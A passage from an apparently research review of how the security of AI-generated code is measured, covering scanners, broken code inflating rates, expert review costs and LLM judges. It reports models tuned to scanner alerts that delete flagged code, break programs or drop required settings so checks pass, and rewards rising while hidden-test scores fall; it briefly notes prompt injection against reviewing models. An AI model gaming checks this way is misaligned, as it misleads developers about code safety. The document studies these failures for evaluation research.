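RedCode supplied 88% of the confirmed weaknesses. It is designed to test whether coding agents will carry out risky actions, so its files are a poor sample of what a model writes when a developer asks for a program. CyberNative is the only dataset that Pourleyli and colleagues describe as model-written, and its code is vulnerable by design. Its 12 confirmed weaknesses account for at most 12 of the 83 files.

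SecurityEval is the closest of the three to ordinary programming tasks, and only 2 of its 37 suspected weaknesses were confirmed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 18%. Pourleyli and colleagues advise against using the overall figure to predict how often code from realistic tasks is exploitable when scanners raise no alerts.

Another problem is that the same model, GPT-5.4-nano, both identifies suspected weaknesses and confirms them. If it misclassifies a harmless pattern as dangerous, it may then accept weak evidence that an exploit worked. Repeating the process five times does not help, because the model makes the same error each time. No human expert checked the verdicts. Almost half of the 120 confirmed weaknesses are cases of predictable random numbers (29) or excessive resource use (27), which are doubtful for the reasons given in the previous section.

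Some of the other 64 are harder to dismiss. Six concern missing authorization, for which neither scanner raised an alert in any of the 1,355 files. Seven are path traversals in files that had passed both scanners. Pourleyli and colleagues also list CWE-338, which covers a type of predictable random number, among the categories the scanners missed entirely, but this may partly reflect labelling. Bandit raised alerts in the collection under CWE-330, the more general entry for the same problem.

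### How broken code raises a security rate

Code can also pass a scanner, or survive an attack, because it doesn't work. The effect on a reported security rate is easy to calculate. Let $w$ be the share of programs that work, $s$ the share of working programs that are secure, and $b$ the share of broken programs that count as secure. The reported rate is

$$S = ws + (1 - w)b$$

Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the file endpoint. Eighty work, and 40 of those are secure. The 20 broken versions all count as secure too, so the reported rate is 60%. A method meant to be safer then breaks another 40 versions, 20 of them secure, and fixes none of the rest. The reported rate rises to 80%, while the number of versions that both work and are secure falls from 40 to 20.

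In practice, $b$ depends on the kind of test. Lunghi and colleagues' results for DeepSeek imply that 85% of the broken BaxBench applications resisted every exploit, compared with 59% of the working ones. On SecEvalPlus, about 11% of the broken programs passed the security tests, compared with 38% of the working ones. The benchmarks differ because an exploit needs a working target, whereas a SecEvalPlus test calls a function and checks the result. A function that crashes therefore usually fails the SecEvalPlus test. Including broken code made DeepSeek's code look safer on BaxBench and less safe on SecEvalPlus.

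Dai and colleagues show how methods for safer generation can exploit this weakness in the measurement. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had written 146 programs for BigCodeBench that worked but were flagged by at least one of three scanners. Dai and colleagues applied four methods to the model and inspected by hand the programs that were no longer flagged but also no longer worked. One method, CodeGuard+, influences which words the model chooses as it writes.

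| Method | Programs that lost their alerts and stopped working (of 146) | Cases in which the method had removed the vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |

Most of these programs had lost the code that contained the flaw, like the emptied function described earlier. A few consisted of junk, such as the word "task" repeated. Eight still contained a vulnerability that all three scanners missed. SVEN also broke 59% of the programs that had worked and raised no alerts, and PromSec broke 70%.

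PromSec hurt GPT-4o's results less, but in a similar way. The share of its BigCodeBench programs without Bearer alerts rose by about five percentage points, while the share that passed all functional tests fell from 60.4% to 46.2%. The share that worked and raised no alert from any of the three scanners fell from 37.7% to 35.6%.

### How much credit should nearly working code get?

The secure-and-functional rate treats a program that fails one test in ten the same as an empty file. Dai and colleagues consider this too harsh, since a developer may be able to finish the program with little effort. They propose a score called SAFE, which gives each alert-free program

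$$\frac{e^{c} - 1}{e - 1}$$

where $c$ is the share of functional tests it passes. A program that passes every test scores 1, one that passes half scores 0.38, and any program with an alert scores 0.

This choice can change which method looks better. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec lowered GPT-4o's strict secure-and-functional rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised its SAFE score from 10.7% to 12.3%. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) says the score assumes partly functional code is useful to developers, but acknowledges that its experiments did not measure the effort needed to complete such code. Partial credit can also overstate security. A version of `get_file` that answers "not found" to every request earns partial credit by passing the tests for missing files, but the flaw may appear only when a developer adds the line that returns a file.

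### The 7- to 21-fold overestimate

Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on an earlier, smaller version of CodeSecEval. They report that static scanners overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. The figures below come from their tests without adversarial prompts and are shares of all the programs they requested.

| Outcome | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL alert | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
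| No Bandit alert | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Passes all unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Runs but fails a unit test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No output | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

The overestimate is the share of programs without a CodeQL alert divided by the share that passes the unit tests, for example 64.8% divided by 3.0% for SafeCoder. But CodeQL only checks for vulnerabilities, while the unit tests check both function and security. Even a perfect scanner would therefore seem to overestimate security, because it would correctly raise no alert on a secure program that gives wrong answers.

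The comparison is fairer if programs that do not run are left out. At most 33.4% of the programs requested from SVEN, 36.4% from SafeCoder and 40.0% from PromSec could both run and be free of alerts. This reduces the overestimate to at most 6-fold for SVEN, 12-fold for SafeCoder and 3-fold for PromSec. Even these ratios don't isolate the scanner's errors, because a program that runs but fails a unit test may be vulnerable or merely incorrect.

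A more basic fault is that the study's combined rates are too high to be correct. Tessa and colleagues say they counted a program as secure and functional only if it passed CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o's review and the unit tests. They report combined rates of 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, but the shares that passed the unit tests alone were 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%, and the combined rates cannot exceed these. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the combined rates almost equal the shares that passed GPT-4o's review (7.0% and 10.1%), so the calculation may have left out the unit tests.

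The individual failures are easier to interpret. In one task, a function receives a request object that stores its data in a field called `form`. PromSec's version contains this line:

```python
data = request.get('data', None)
```

The program calls `get` on an object that has no such method, so it stops with an error. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o rated it secure. Another task was to write a function that creates a private encryption key. PromSec returned a script that creates a key but never defines the function, so every test failed, though a developer could fix that quickly. Tessa and colleagues consider the script secure on its own, although it prints the private key to the screen.

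### What happens when code is tuned to a scanner

A scanner's verdict becomes less reliable once a model has used its alerts to revise the code. Lunghi and colleagues tested this on RiskyPy with four kinds of scanner feedback. Two had the model rewrite a finished program until Bandit or Semgrep stopped raising alerts. The other two intervened while the model was writing. One of these, called Steering, works as follows:

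1. Semgrep checks the program after each new line.
2. If it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This can happen up to five times per program.

The 12 comparisons mentioned earlier tested four kinds of feedback with each of three models. Where the share of working, alert-free programs rose significantly, it rose by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share of programs that worked and that the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek. In the other ten, it fell in seven and stayed the same in one, so small samples don't fully explain the lack of significant gains.

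With steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and raised no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share that worked and were secure according to the judge rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that tuning can hide vulnerabilities without fixing them, but false alarms probably explain more of the difference here. Before any tuning, about 45% of DeepSeek's programs worked and raised an alert even though the judge considered them secure. Clearing those alerts improves the scanner's score without making the programs more secure.

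Some fixes may also have hidden a flaw from the scanner without removing it. In 28 of the 354 cases where an alert interrupted DeepSeek, the alert disappeared and the program still worked, but the judge or the tests found it insecure. Some of these programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw. In 64 cases the program went from insecure to secure and kept working, often because the model had replaced an unsafe XML parser with a safe one. A model that reviewed its own code without any scanner gained 11.0 points, almost as much as the 11.9 gained with Steering.

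Tuning did more harm on BaxBench because of the alert about the listen address, which led models to remove the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. They typically changed the address to one that accepts connections only from inside the same container, so neither the functional tests nor the exploits could reach the application. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and raised no alert rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%.

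Checking with a different scanner only partly solves the problem. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their RiskyPy programs in response to Bandit's alerts. The share of programs without Bandit alerts rose from under 10% to between 52% and 60%, but the share that worked fell by about half. The researchers treat Semgrep as an independent check, and it also raised far fewer alerts after the repairs. But Semgrep and Bandit have rules for many of the same patterns, and broken programs tend to pass both.

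Tests that the model never sees are a better check. Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds of feedback on its CWEval programs, then scored them with the benchmark's hidden tests. With CodeQL feedback, the share of programs that passed CodeQL rose by 5.0 points. The share that passed both the functional and security tests rose by 6.7 points, which is only about eight of the 119 tasks but shows that tuning to a scanner can bring real gains.

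Le and colleagues trained a small model with rewards from functional tests and a static analyser. As training continued, the rewards kept rising, but performance on the hidden tests eventually declined. By the end, 38.8% of the model's outputs were both secure and functional, compared with 49.3% when the security reward came from observed attacks instead. Le and colleagues designed the attack-based reward themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

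Running the code does not by itself prevent this kind of failure. In another version of the five-round experiment, a model wrote security tests that included the output it expected from a correct program. The share of programs that passed these tests rose by 11.8 percentage points, while the share that passed the hidden tests fell by 1.7. If the expected output is wrong, a correct program fails the test, and the model may break the program to make it pass.

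## How reliable is expert review, and what does it cost?

In manual review, an expert judges what each program should allow and whether an attacker could make it do more. Reviewers can therefore catch flaws that no rule or test describes. But they can also misjudge what a program should do, just as someone writing a test can expect the wrong output, and two reviewers may disagree about the same code. Each review also takes an expert's time.

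### Forms of review

In the narrowest form of expert review, the reviewer receives a program and a CWE number and decides whether that weakness is present, as Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers did. In open-ended reading, the reviewer looks for any vulnerability. The two engineers who labelled RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues worked this way.

In a checklist audit, the reviewer goes through a list of security requirements and records whether the program meets each one. A common list for web applications is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) explains that each requirement has a CWE number and that the reviewer must adapt it to the application. The lowest of the three ASVS levels is "the bare minimum that any application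 should strive for".

In a manual penetration test, the analyst attacks the running program. In a systematic test, the analyst writes the test cases before running them. In an exploratory test, the analyst makes up attacks along the way, guided by experience and the program's responses so far. Elder and colleagues derived their systematic tests from ASVS, so an audit and a penetration test can be the same exercise.

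The verdict can depend on the form of review. Suppose a model writes a version of `get_file` that serves private files and blocks path traversal but still lacks the ownership check.

| Form of review | Question for the reviewer | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling for CWE-22 | Can a file name lead outside the folder? | Secure |
| Open-ended reading | Is there any vulnerability? | Vulnerable, if the reviewer realises that the files are private |
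| Checklist audit | Does the program meet each requirement? | Vulnerable, if the list covers access to other users' records |
| Penetration test | Can an attacker get something they shouldn't? | Vulnerable, if the tester tries a second account |

Finding the missing check requires asking who should be allowed to read the file. A general scanner rule can't determine this, but a reviewer can look for evidence in the task description and the code. The description may call the uploads "personal documents". The upload endpoint may store a user ID with each file, and other endpoints may compare that ID with the logged-in user's. If the intended access is still unclear, the reviewer can ask whoever requested the program.

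People other than a record's owner may need access to it. A payslip, for example, might be meant for the employee and the payroll department, but not for the employee's manager. A check that admits only the employee would be secure but would stop the payroll department from doing its work, while a check that admits every manager would be a vulnerability. A reviewer of a lone benchmark function usually has only the task description and may have to guess who should have access.

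### Two engineers, 50 programs

The two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study, who had eight and seven years of experience, independently reviewed 50 programs. One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. They disagreed on 17 programs, and in 15 of those cases the more lenient engineer accepted a program that the stricter one rejected. They agreed that 15 programs were secure and 18 were not.

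| | Strict engineer: secure | Strict engineer: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient engineer: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Lenient engineer: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agreed on 33 programs, or 66%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Suppose each engineer had handed out the same number of "secure" labels without looking at the code. Both would have said "secure" for 20.4% of programs (0.60 × 0.34) and "insecure" for 26.4% (0.40 × 0.66), so they would have agreed on 46.8%. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier to compare scanners with reviewers, corrects for this:

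$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.468}{1 - 0.468} = \frac{0.192}{0.532} \approx 0.36$$

On a widely used scale, this counts as "fair" agreement. With only 50 programs, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

Most of the disagreement comes from one engineer being stricter than the other. The lenient engineer called 13 more programs secure, so the two had to disagree on at least 13, even if they would have ranked the programs in the same order of safety. With these totals, they could have agreed on at most 37 of 50 programs, for a kappa of 0.51. The engineers may therefore have seen much the same risks in the code but differed on how much risk makes a program insecure.

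### Why other reviewers reached 0.94

Firouzi and Ghafari's two student reviewers reached a kappa of 0.94 on the 108 programs they both read. With 39% of programs vulnerable, this means they disagreed on about three. The students were less experienced than the engineers, so experience can't explain their higher agreement.

The students had a much narrower question to answer. A reviewer looking only for SQL injection can find each database query and check whether the user's data ends up in the command. An open-ended review combines many such questions, and reviewers can disagree on each one. If two reviewers agree 95% of the time on each of ten independent weaknesses, they agree on all ten about 60% of the time. Their overall verdicts will match more often than that, because two reviewers can call a program insecure for different reasons.

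In the study of Copilot code covered in Firouzi and Ghafari's survey, two people inspected code that scanners had flagged and agreed with a kappa of 0.82, which falls between the two previous results. They knew from the alerts where to look, but still had to judge whether each alert was right.

The reliability of expert review also depends on how "secure" is defined. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers decided whether a weakness was present, whereas Lunghi and colleagues' engineers had to imagine the context of the task and judge whether an attacker could exploit the program in it. For a program that fetches any web address its user enters, one engineer might picture a tool on the user's own laptop and another a public server. They could then reach different verdicts even though both applied the definition correctly.

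Even reviewers who imagine the same context may set different thresholds for what counts as a vulnerability. For example, if a program writes detailed error messages to a log, an attacker who can already read the log might learn something useful. One reviewer might call this a vulnerability and another bad practice.

The kappa of 0.94 may overstate how well the students agreed before discussing their labels. Firouzi and Ghafari describe how the students resolved disagreements through discussion, then say that they reached 0.94 "in the end". If kappa was calculated after some of those discussions, the original agreement was lower. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because two reviewers can make the same mistake, such as believing that a broken hash function is safe.

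### What this does to scanner scores

When a study treats human labels as the truth, every tool's score depends on how strict the reviewers were. If a scanner flagged exactly the 20 programs that the lenient engineer called insecure, its precision and recall would both be 100% against that engineer's labels. Against the strict engineer's labels, its precision would be 90% (18 of 20) and its recall 55% (18 of 33). A scanner that flagged exactly the programs the strict engineer called insecure would have 55% precision and 90% recall against the lenient engineer's labels.

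A tool with a recall of 55% may thus do as well as an experienced engineer on a question this open. Semgrep's recall of 54% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study can't be defended this way, because the question there was narrow and a second reader almost always confirmed the first one's label.

When reviewers disagree, many research teams settle the label by discussion or ask another expert to decide. This gives each program one label, but the label depends on the threshold those people use for calling code vulnerable, and another team might use a different one. A study can show how the disagreement affects its results by publishing both reviewers' original labels and scoring each tool against each set.

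### How many flaws reviewers find

Agreement between two reviewers can't reveal flaws that both missed. To measure how often reviewers miss flaws, researchers give them code with known flaws and count how many they find. The experiments below used human-written code and predate current coding models, so they are evidence about reviewers in general, not about how well people review generated code.

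In an experiment first published in 2013 and included in the dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, researchers hired 30 people to review a small content management system with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely between reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted it. People who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. This resembles the difference between the two engineers, since a stricter reader catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms.

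How often reviewers find a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change that contained one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check the user's input. The SQL injection flaw was found by 52 of 80 reviewers (65%), while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked quantity.

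The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked quantity. The remaining 60 reviewers, 41% of the total, never found the flaw they were given. Some mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

SQL injection has a familiar form, and scanners have rules for it. The unchecked quantity is more like the missing ownership check, because the reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. If this result carries over to generated code, reviewers who aren't security specialists may miss some of the same flaws that scanners miss.

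A later experiment tested whether instructions and checklists help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review a 160-line Java change that handled user registration. The change had two flaws: it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated hash function. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups.

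| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, 72% of reviewers given a security instruction (84 of 117) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 24% of those without the instruction (8 of 33). The share tripled, but Braz and colleagues report that instructed reviewers were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability because they use a ratio of odds.

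The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws. Many people who missed MD5 said they lacked the knowledge. One had considered the algorithm during the review and judged it a good choice. A reviewer who follows a checklist to the right line still has to know what is wrong with it. An ASVS audit by a specialist may still be useful, since most of the participants were general software engineers, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

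These rates suggest that one reviewer is often too few. If reviewers missed flaws independently, at least one of two reviewers given a security instruction would find the logged password 71% of the time (1 − 0.54²) and MD5 86% of the time (1 − 0.38²). Reaching 95% would take five reviewers for the logged password and four for MD5. In practice it could take more, because reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge miss the same flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier work that called manual review expensive and impractical for this reason.

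The rule for combining readers' verdicts matters as much as the number of readers. If a study counts a flaw only when both readers report it independently, the chance of recording it falls to 21% for the logged password and 38% for MD5.

### Trust and fatigue when reviewing generated code

Recent experiments look at how people respond to code they believe a model wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose the better of two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Both patches in each pair compiled and passed the relevant tests.

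The researchers then told the participants that a person had written one patch and a language model had written the other, and let them change their minds. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the patch labeled as human-written, and a few admitted to the bias.

The experiment measured which patch people preferred, so it doesn't show that a label makes reviewers miss flaws or invent them. But if a label can change a choice between two plausible patches, it could also change a borderline security verdict. A study that compares human and generated code by manual review should therefore hide from the reviewers who or what wrote each program.

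Labelling code as AI-generated may also affect how long a review takes. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed Python files with planted faults. Some saw a header stating that an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, had generated part of the code, and others saw the same lines without the header. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but took more time.

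Too much trust is also a risk. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 30 professionals, in which developers who used a deliberately poisoned coding tool were more likely to write insecure code, even though they could reject its suggestions. In a workshop for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), participants wrote 64 notes about the problems of reviewing generated code. Notes about trust received 12 of the 17 votes that marked a problem as dangerous. The researchers classified five notes as concerning too little trust, two as concerning too much, and six as concerning mental effort. These are opinions from one workshop and don't show how often too little or too much trust leads to a wrong verdict.

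Fatigue is harder to study in short experiments. The eye-tracking sessions lasted up to 10 minutes and the patch experiment up to 75, whereas labeling 1,000 programs takes one person weeks. Firouzi and Ghafari's main reviewer read ten answers to each task, and by the tenth could easily assume it had the same flaw as the previous nine. The second reviewer read only one answer per task, so the kappa of 0.94 may not reflect such mistakes. A simple check would be to show the main reviewer some early programs again near the end and count how many verdicts change.

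### Hours and money

In studies that combine scanning and manual review, the manual review usually takes most of the time. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* scanned 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. Running the scanners was fairly easy, but checking the alerts by hand became the main bottleneck and limited how many files the researchers could analyse. Many snippets were incomplete or didn't compile, and the surrounding project was usually missing, so it was hard to decide whether an alert was a real vulnerability.

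Reviewers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the snippets. This is far below the 39% in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, partly because many requests in real conversations have little to do with security, whereas benchmark tasks are designed to provoke a weakness. The 2% is also a minimum, because the reviewers had limited time and could count a flaw only if a scanner had raised an alert about it.

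The eye-tracking study gives a rough basis for estimating the cost of a larger review. Its files averaged 77 lines, and participants had up to 10 minutes for each. At 10 minutes per reading, two people need 333 hours to read 1,000 programs of that length. They also have to discuss their disagreements. If each discussion takes five minutes of both reviewers' time, the total in hours is

$$H = \frac{N\,(2t + 2du)}{60}$$

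where $N$ is the number of programs, $t$ the minutes per reading, $d$ the share of programs on which the reviewers disagree, and $u$ the minutes per discussion. The table uses a disagreement rate of 3% for a narrow question, as in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, and 34% for an open one, as in Lunghi and colleagues'.

| Plan for 1,000 programs | Readings | Discussions | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
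| One reader | 1,000 | 0 | 167 |
| One reader, with a second for 100 programs (narrow question) | 1,100 | 3 | 184 |
| Two readers, narrow question | 2,000 | 30 | 338 |
| Two readers, open question | 2,000 | 340 | 390 |

At six hours a day, 390 hours of careful reading would take 65 working days. It would cost $39,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. At the speed Pourleyli and colleagues recorded, Bandit and Semgrep would need about a minute for 1,000 programs. This difference in time and cost explains much of the interest in using language models as judges instead of people.

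The estimate depends heavily on the 10-minute figure. A six-line function like `get_file` takes less time to read, and a whole web application takes far more. Hurrying can also make reviewers miss problems. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, and people with longer interruptions were less likely to find it.

Reviewing a random sample takes less time. Two readers could label 200 of the 1,000 programs in 78 hours and estimate the share of vulnerable programs to within about 6 percentage points. But Lunghi and colleagues' engineers differed by 26 points on the same programs. Labeling more programs would reduce the sampling error without reducing this disagreement, so a team with limited time should first agree on what counts as exploitable and test the definition on a few dozen programs.

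Reading all the code in a large application is impractical. Elder and colleagues studied OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. At 77 lines per 10 minutes, one person would need about 8,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, to read it once. The researchers therefore attacked the running system by hand without examining its source code. The whole study, which also covered automated tools, took four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time and 20 months of part-time work. It also relied on part-time help from an undergraduate and the results of assignments from a large security course.

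Elder and colleagues found that manual penetration testing still uncovered at least as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated tools. They had set out to replicate an earlier study of smaller systems, which found the tools faster. One possible reason for the difference is that the hours counted include the time people spend checking the tools' alerts.

Findings per hour is a useful measure for a company that wants to fix as many flaws as it can afford to find. It is less useful for measuring how secure a model's code is, because a benchmark requires a verdict on every program, including those in which the reviewer finds nothing. The dissertation on reviewers also examined the Chrome and Firefox programmes that pay outsiders for each flaw they report, and found that they compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Such rewards have the same limitation,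 because if nobody reports a flaw in a program, the company can't tell whether the program is secure or whether nobody looked.

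## Can a language model stand in for the expert reviewer?

A model judge is a language model asked whether a program is secure. Like a human reviewer, it can use the task description, but it costs far less. If a judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each program, a thousand programs take three million tokens, or $30 at an assumed price of $10 per million, compared with about $39,000 for two human readers on an open question. The saving is useful only if we know how often the judge passes insecure programs and how often it flags secure ones.

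### How a model judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judge is a single prompt. One for the file endpoint might read:

```text
Task: write an endpoint that returns a file the user has uploaded.
Code: (the six lines of get_file)
The code is insecure if an attacker could exploit it in the
setting that the task describes.
Answer "secure" or "insecure". If it is insecure, give the line,
the CWE number and an attack.
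```

The definition of "insecure" matters as much for a language model judge as for a human reviewer. With the definition above, the judge has to decide whether the files are private. Asking the judge for an attack gives a person something to check.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some studies run it several times and take a majority vote. If the model has a 20% chance of misjudging a program and the runs are independent, a majority vote of five runs is wrong about 6% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every run.

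A judge with access to the whole repository can also check other endpoints for signs that files have owners, as a human reviewer would. Some judges can run code, and a judge that carries out an attack, as in Pourleyli and colleagues' pipeline, is performing a runtime test.

### Early judges flagged almost everything

Dai and colleagues also tried two language models on the 42 programs they checked by hand. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs, but also 18 of the 21 secure ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42. Qwen matched the human verdict on 23 programs, the same number as CodeQL, which flagged almost nothing. Qwen flagged one program for leaking sensitive data through its log, although the program had no logging. Dai and colleagues left both models out of their combined security scores because of the false positives.

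*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng et al., 2025) reports similar behavior from GPT-4o. The model had to say whether each of 531 programs was vulnerable, with no hint about which weakness to look for. Its recall on the 477 vulnerable programs was 99.6%, but the published recall and F1 score imply that it also flagged 52 of the 54 secure ones.

For their benchmark, CoV-Eval, Mou and colleagues therefore asked only whether a program contains the weakness that its task was designed to provoke. They trained a judge, VC-Judge, by fine-tuning the small model Llama 3 8B on labelled programs. Across three test sets, VC-Judge agreed with human labels on 74% to 78% of programs, compared with 70% to 75% for GPT-4o and 56% to 71% for CodeQL. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B agreed with the human labels on 57% to 68%.

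On one of these sets, GPT-4o's security rate was 13 percentage points below the human figure, CodeQL's was 34 points above it, and VC-Judge's was within 1.4 points of it. VC-Judge still disagreed with the humans on 22% of the programs, so its total was accurate because its errors largely cancelled out, as Semgrep's did in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. Its agreement with the humans may also be inflated, because the test set may overlap with its training data. That data included 216 generated programs from the benchmark's own tasks, and the percentages for the test set fit a total of 216.

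### A newer judge and two engineers

Lunghi and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.1, as the judge for RiskyPy. They tested it on the 50 programs that two engineers had labelled, with the same definition of "secure". The judge agreed with the lenient engineer on 74% of programs and with the strict one on 72%. The engineers agreed with each other on 33 programs (66%), and the judge gave the same label to 28 of those (85%).

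The judge agreed with each engineer more often than the engineers agreed with each other, partly because of how agreement is counted. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third verdict must match one of them, so the judge got 17 matches from the 17 disputed programs whatever it answered. A judge that matched only 25 of the 33 undisputed labels would still have agreed with the engineers 67% of the time on average. The 85% is a better guide to accuracy, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 93%.

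The published kappas also show that the judge erred on the lenient side. They are possible only if it called 29 of the 50 programs secure, one fewer than the lenient engineer did. It passed 4 of the 18 programs that both engineers had rejected and flagged 1 of the 15 that both had accepted.

| Judge | Programs | Vulnerable programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Dai and colleagues' sample | 20 of 21 (95%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
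| Llama 3.3 70B | Dai and colleagues' sample | 21 of 21 (100%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| GPT-4o | Mou and colleagues' detection test | 475 of 477 (>99%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Lunghi and colleagues' undisputed programs | 14 of 18 (78%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The older judges flagged nearly all secure code as vulnerable, while GPT-5.1 raised few false alarms but missed some vulnerable programs. Not all of this improvement is due to the model, because the studies used different code and prompts, and the last row leaves out programs the engineers disagreed on. Still, GPT-5.1's recall and specificity add up to 1.71, while random guessing would give about 1. Semgrep's added up to 1.22 against Firouzi and Ghafari's labels.

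### Models that search whole projects

Companies now sell models to find vulnerabilities in entire codebases. Anthropic released Claude Code Security as a research preview in February 2026. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that the tool traces data through a program, checks its findings in several stages and rates its confidence in each. A person must approve any patch. In the successor product, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the model re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it. This step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a flaw that the first pass didn't report. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* notes that OpenAI's equivalent, now called Codex Security, launched as Aardvark in late 2025.

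Like other methods that only read source code, these tools can't check how a program is configured when it goes live. CSIS also warns of prompt injection, in which text inside the reviewed code acts as an instruction to the model. A misleading comment could have a similar effect without any attacker. If generated code has the comment "only the owner can reach this folder" above `get_file` but no such check, the reviewing model might wrongly treat the folder as protected.

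Models have become much better at finding known flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a person would have to read.

### How many of the findings are real?

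Anthropic (2026) has the largest public record of human checks on vulnerabilities reported by language models. It uses its models to search open-source software and publishes the totals on a dashboard. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The programme gives priority to severe flaws, so the rate may differ for the other 31,590.

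The 94.2% is the share of findings that the firms hired by Anthropic considered real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Counting only exploitable vulnerabilities would give a lower rate.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, questions the rate. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. It asks how the rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated.

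The duplicates are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic uses the label for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Duplicates inflate the total, but they aren't wrong. Some withdrawn entries are retractions, but others were only moved to a new entry after an edit. The number of fixes also depends on how much time maintainers have, and the dashboard shows a higher count of 629 patched flaws. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, compares the two sets of figures and concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading.

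The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, provide a more independent check. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, most with a way to reproduce the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 (11%) |
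| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

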